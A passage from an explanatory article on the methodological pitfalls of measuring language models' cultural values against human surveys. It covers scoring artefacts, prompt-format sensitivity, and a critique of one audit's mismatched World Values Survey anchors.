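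| Model's answer | Average distance from a person | Score, dividing by 5 | Score, dividing by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Always 4 | 1.4 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Each option equally often | 1.6 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Always 1 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

These scores are the same whether the question is about God or taxes. The model that always answers 3 scores highest, even though it expresses no view on anything. Dividing by five also inflates every model's score, since a model that answers 1 when the person answers 5 still scores 0.20.

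Comparing whole distributions has a different weakness, because it can make a model that picks options at random appear much closer to one country than to another. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes the standard method, which uses the Wasserstein distance. For ordered options, this is the average number of steps that one set of answers has to move to match the other. The random model scores 1, a perfect match, for a country whose answers are spread evenly across the options, but only 0.65 for a country where everyone answers 4.

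Models may answer survey questions at random. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which models' survey answers moved towards randomness after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options.

A model can also appear closer to one country only because people there use the scale as the model does. In the three imaginary countries below, people rank benevolence above security and security above power. A model gives all three values a 4:

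| Country | Benevolence | Security | Power | Model's score, dividing by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, where people choose extremes | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| G, where people stay near the middle | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.80 |
| H, where people tend to agree | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.87 |

The model seems to fit H best, but only because people in H also give high ratings. Centring the ratings would put the model equally far from G and H, and even further from F. Comparing rankings is safer because it shows that the model rates no value above the others.

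*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found the midpoint problem in practice, with models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of almost every dimension. Countries with moderate scores would therefore look well represented. The study concluded that distance from the survey results was not enough on its own, and introduced a measure that also accounts for how far a model's answers for a country differ from the global average.

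Researchers can guard against these effects by reporting what a model with no views would score. For example, Czolgowski and Iyasele compared three models with respondents from three countries and found the largest distance, 0.436 on a scale from 0 to 1, between Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, and Chinese respondents. A model that always chose the midpoint of a five-point scale would have a distance of only 0.30 if respondents' answers were evenly spread. Qwen3-4B was also by far the smallest of the three models, so the result may reflect its general ability more than where it was built.

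### How presentation changes a model's answers

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed only the direction of the options and whether the models replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. This threshold is low because country averages lie close together. On a four-point question, moving one answer in three to the next option would nearly reach it. But many alignment studies try to detect differences of this size.

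They also asked the models to judge cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, individualist or collectivist. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three of Hofstede's six dimensions. So did telling the models to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The effect of the role is less worrying, since a manager and an applicant might reasonably want different things from a letter.

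In another experiment, the researchers told models to answer for particular countries. The distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the distance between countries' answers. After a program optimised the instructions, it was 1.94 times. Part of this difference arises because a model has to choose a whole option, whereas country averages fall between the options and tend to cluster.

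Whether the scale has a neutral option can also determine the result. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. When Khan and colleagues offered a neutral answer, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries. When they removed that option, the preferences returned. Neither format is obviously right, because a forced choice can turn a negligible leaning into a ranking, and a model can choose the neutral option even when it has a real leaning. A fair comparison with people requires at least that they had the same options.

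Free-text answers don't require a choice of scale, but researchers disagree about their effect. *Break the Checkbox* (2025) found that models often matched countries better when they could answer freely. Didenko and colleagues mention an earlier check in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither side.

### Tests from 2026

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on factual questions and on questions about values and politics. Their measure of consistency is the share of versions of a question to which a model gave its most common answer:

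| What changed | Factual questions | Value and political questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Changing the wording had much less effect than changing how the options were presented. The scores for option order are very low. A model that ignored the content and always picked the first of four options would score 0.25 if each option were listed first in turn.

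These two figures call for some caution. Kamal and colleagues explain how they matched relabelled options to their original meanings, but are less clear about how they matched reordered options on value questions. If they compared some answers by letter rather than by content, a model that chose the same answer in every order would look inconsistent. The figure of 0.485 for factual questions raises the same doubt, since a model that can answer a question correctly should choose the right option wherever it appears.

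Didenko and colleagues found more stability. They gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible choices and scored each model on Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions by how often it chose the option that counted towards one end. They varied the topic and the role the model played. For 11 models, they also varied the language (English or Russian) and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The models' ranking stayed much the same, even when their scores moved by more than 20 per cent of the scale.

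A stable ranking of models supports the claim that one model is more secular than another, but not the claim that a model is closer to Sweden than to Egypt, because that depends on the model's actual score. If a model's secular score is 0.55 in one role and 0.75 in another, it may match a different country each time.

Repeating a question does not remove bias caused by the order of the options. A model biased towards the last option will show that bias every time the options appear in the same order, so its answers will be highly repeatable but still biased. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which simulated respondents to the European Social Survey, acknowledges that it never varied the order of the options.

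Researchers usually correct for option-order effects by reversing the options in half the trials. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) did this with a small model, Phi-3-mini, after finding that reversal moved its average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversal corrects the average but can create false variety. If a model always chooses the last of five options on a question about religion, reversing half the trials will make it answer 1 half the time and 5 the other half. It will then seem to reproduce the answers of a country divided between devout and indifferent people. Researchers therefore need to report the results for each order as well as the average.

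Results also depend on how researchers obtain a model's distribution of answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, who compared three methods: reading the model's internal probabilities, sampling many answers, and asking the model to state what percentage of people would choose each option. Stated percentages came closest to people's answers. Some models could describe a group's opinions accurately but failed to reproduce them when answering as its members. A poor result from sampling may therefore reflect how a model produces single answers rather than what it has learned about the group.

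### Language and missing answers

The language of a survey can bias both people's answers and a model's. Many studies question a model in English and compare its answers with those of people who answered in Bulgarian or Korean. If the Bulgarian wording raises people's ratings by 0.3, the model will look closer to Bulgarians or further from them, depending on its own answer. Questioning the model in Bulgarian would give it the same wording, but it may react to the language in ways that Bulgarians do not. Using local languages did not help most of the models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested, but it modestly improved alignment in a study of 64 countries that Czolgowski and Iyasele cite.

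Refusals bias scores when models decline the most divisive questions. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions with an average alignment of 0.75, and would have averaged 0.50 on the other 20. Its published score is 0.75, but it would have scored 0.70 on the full survey. Another model that answers all 100 questions and scores 0.72 will appear worse than the first, although it is better aligned. Comparing models only on the questions they all answered is fairer, but leaves out much of what people disagree about.

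### Whether human questionnaires work on models

Even if a model's answers are stable, they may not measure the same thing as people's answers. If a questionnaire had measurement invariance between people and models, answers to related questions would correlate in the same way in both groups. Testing this requires many models, just as testing a questionnaire on humans requires many people.

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models 45 questionnaires designed for humans, covering values, personality, well-being and other subjects. They reduced each model's answers on each questionnaire to one score that captured how the models differed, then looked for patterns across all 45 questionnaires. The largest pattern accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance in these scores, and the next largest for 12.0 per cent.

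The main pattern ran from models that more readily agreed with statements about inner experience, such as feelings and bodily sensations, to models that more readily agreed with socially desirable statements. When told to respond as a typical human, the models disagreed less on answers closely related to this pattern. This suggests that they differ partly in what they claim about themselves. For example, a low rating for hedonism may mean only that the developer trained the model not to claim bodily pleasures.

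Scores on the pattern ranged from −10.34 for GPT-5.4-Pro to 8.05 for a model from Cohere. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, so even models from the same developer could be far apart. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro differ on a value questionnaire, this general tendency may explain the difference, rather than the value being measured.

The explanation is incomplete, because six properties of the statements, including inner experience and social desirability, accounted for only 22.1 per cent of the variance in how strongly the statements were related to the pattern. Plisiecki and colleagues also compared models only with one another, not with people, so their study does not directly test invariance. A direct test would face a version of Galton's problem, because models built by a few companies from similar text are not independent cases.

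The World Values Survey and Schwartz's questionnaires are public, as are many of the results, so models have probably encountered them in training. A model that predicts Egyptian opinion may be recalling a published table. This is fine for forecasting, but it reveals little about how the model would advise an Egyptian. Training data may also have included the finding that benevolence and power conflict, so a model could reproduce Schwartz's circle without having any priorities of its own. Paraphrasing the questions is a weak check, since a model may still recognise them. A better check is to write new questions about the same values and see whether the results agree.

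The link between models' stated values and their behaviour looks weak. Didenko and colleagues report results from a study called STONIC, which compared models' answers to the 40 portraits with the values they expressed when completing situations in free text. Across 14 models, the median within-model rank correlation was 0.04. Other research found correlations below 0.3 between models' stated values and their choices in a donation task. People's answers also depend on the method, as the moderate correlations between Schwartz's two questionnaires show, but a correlation near zero means that a model's questionnaire profile barely predicts the values it expresses in free text.

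### An audit of individualism in AI advice

One response is to study advice directly. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. The imagined users came from ten countries. American users wrote in English without naming their country. Users from the other nine countries presented each dilemma in three ways: in the local language, in the local language with the country named, and in English with the country named.

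This produced 840 answers. Two other models scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores. For each dilemma, each country also had an anchor, which was its average answer to a related World Values Survey question, rescaled to run from 1 to 5.

The advice scored 0.76 points higher than the anchors on average. This gap averaged 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85, and negative only for Japan, at −0.43. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models' advice favours Western individualism and reflects an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-oriented society.

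The anchors do not support these conclusions. In the IHSN Survey Catalog, a public index of survey data, most of the question numbers that the audit gives belong to other topics:

| Dilemmas | Topic according to the audit | Number given | Topic in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wife's career | Gender roles | Q75 | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage | Divorce | Q45 | Greater respect for authority in future |
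| Leaving parents; reporting a relative | Obedience | Q31 | Whether men make better business executives |
| Defying parents, a manager or a doctor | Authority | Q71 | Confidence in the government |
| Seeing a therapist; missing a religious event | Religion | Q6 | Importance of religion |

Only the question on religion clearly matches. The survey's question about obedience is Q17, and its question about divorce is Q185. The list comes from the Chinese data, but the catalogue's German entry for Q75 and American entry for Q45 have the same labels. The three dilemmas with the largest gaps, about a wife's career and the two marriages, all have mismatched anchors.

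The numbers could be misprints and the underlying data correct, but the anchors suggest otherwise. On "divorce", Germany's anchor is 2.35 and South Korea's is 3.67, which would make Germans more traditional than South Koreans. On "gender roles", Germany's is 2.09 and Russia's is 2.75. Both results would be surprising if the anchors measured the topics that the audit names.

The rescaling is also doubtful. The audit gives several countries an anchor of exactly 1.00 or 5.00 and explains that their averages lie at the ends of the answer scale. On confidence in the government, every Chinese respondent would have had to express a great deal of confidence and every Mexican none at all. The catalogue's American answer counts for the same question give an unweighted average of 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 4. The audit's stated formula turns this into

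1 + 4 × (2.92 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 3.56

but the audit's anchor is 4.10. One possible explanation is that the calculation stretched the anchors between the lowest and highest country averages and not between the ends of the answer scale. An anchor of 5 would then mean only "the most individualist of the countries included".

If so, the anchors would average near the middle of the scale whatever people believed. The published figures imply an average anchor of about 3.05 and an average advice score of about 3.81. The gap of 0.76 is therefore close to the distance between the average advice score and the midpoint, and depends little on what people in the ten countries think.

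The anchors also account for most of the contrast between countries. The gaps for Nigeria and Japan differ by 2.28. Only 0.23 of that comes from the advice, which averaged 3.91 for Nigerian users and 3.68 for Japanese users, and the other 2.05 comes from the anchors. Japan's anchors may have a further problem because the World Values Survey mostly used face-to-face interviews, but Japanese respondents answered online or by post, where people may feel less pressure to give approved answers.

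### The advice scores and the user's wishes

The instructions for scoring the advice named the user's country, so the two judging models may have rated the same advice differently for an Indian and a German. The models' scores correlated at 0.575, which gives their average a reliability of 0.73 by the Spearman-Brown formula, but this doesn't rule out a shared bias. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that both models may lean towards individualism and recommends checking them against native speakers.

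The users in the dilemmas also make clear what they want. The wife says, "I do not want to give up my career." An adviser who helps people act on their own priorities would tell her how to keep it, whatever her country, and would receive an individualist score. She also isn't the average person an anchor describes, because she is already in conflict with her family. The audit therefore can't distinguish a preference for individualism from a willingness to help the person who is asking.

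A mirrored set of dilemmas could show whether a model's advice follows the user's wishes or favors independence. In one, a woman might want to leave work to run the household while her friends press her to continue. If the advice scores 4.2 on the original dilemma and 1.8 on the mirrored one, it follows the user's wishes. If it scores 4.2 on both, it favors independence.

The audit's comparisons that do not use the anchors are more informative. When users wrote in their own language, naming their country lowered the average score from 3.94 to 3.74, meaning the models gave slightly more collectivist advice. When the country was already clear, switching from English to the local language lowered Claude's score by 0.14 and raised Gemini's by 0.14. These differences are small, and their statistical significance would be borderline at best after correcting for testing three models. Machine translation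 may also have changed the tone of the prompts.

For the gap of 0.76 to reflect a difference in values, five conditions would have to hold:

- The anchors would have to cover the same choices as the dilemmas.
- A 3 would have to mean the same for a survey average as for a piece of advice.
- The scores would have to stay the same when the judges did not know the user's country.
- The gap would have to survive rewording, professional translation and mirrored dilemmas.
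- People in each country would have to give less individualist advice than the models to the same user.

The most direct test would be to have people in each country answer the dilemmas, then have local readers score their advice and the models' advice without knowing which was which. The audit's statistical significance (p < 0.001) cannot replace such a test, because collecting more answers does not correct a wrong reference point.

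### How to separate the three explanations

Researchers who find a gap between a model and people can work through the following steps:

1. Check the human data. Confirm that each survey question covers the intended topic, recalculate at least one country's average from the answer counts, and note differences in sampling, language and interview method.
2. Vary the presentation. Reverse the options, reword the questions, use more than one language, and report refusals. If the gap changes direction between reasonable versions, it is not evidence of a difference in values.
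3. Check the formula. Calculate what a model would score by always choosing the midpoint, by always giving the most common answer and by answering at random. Then repeat the comparison with centred scores or rankings.
4. Check the meaning. Test whether related questions go together among models as they do among people, and whether the results hold for new questions and for the advice or decisions of interest.
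5. Compare the model with individuals. If it is closer to graduates than to other people within every country, part of a country's gap may come from its mix of people. Reweight the countries to the same mix of age, education and religion.
6. Compare similar people across countries. A gap that still differs between them may be cultural, once researchers have looked for translation errors and traits that the reweighting left out.

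Suppose people in country A average 4.6 for tradition on a six-point scale and a model averages 3.6, a gap of 1.0. Averaging over several question wordings and option orders raises the model's score to 3.8 and reduces the gap to 0.8. Across all values, people in A average 4.5 and the model averages 4.1. Centring the scores by subtracting these averages puts tradition at +0.1 for people and −0.3 for the model, which reduces the gap to 0.4.

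The same steps leave a gap of 0.1 in country B, so the model is 0.3 further from A than from B. If giving A the same mix of people as B lowers A's gap from 0.4 to 0.3, the difference in mix accounts for 0.1 of that 0.3. Culture might explain the remaining 0.2.
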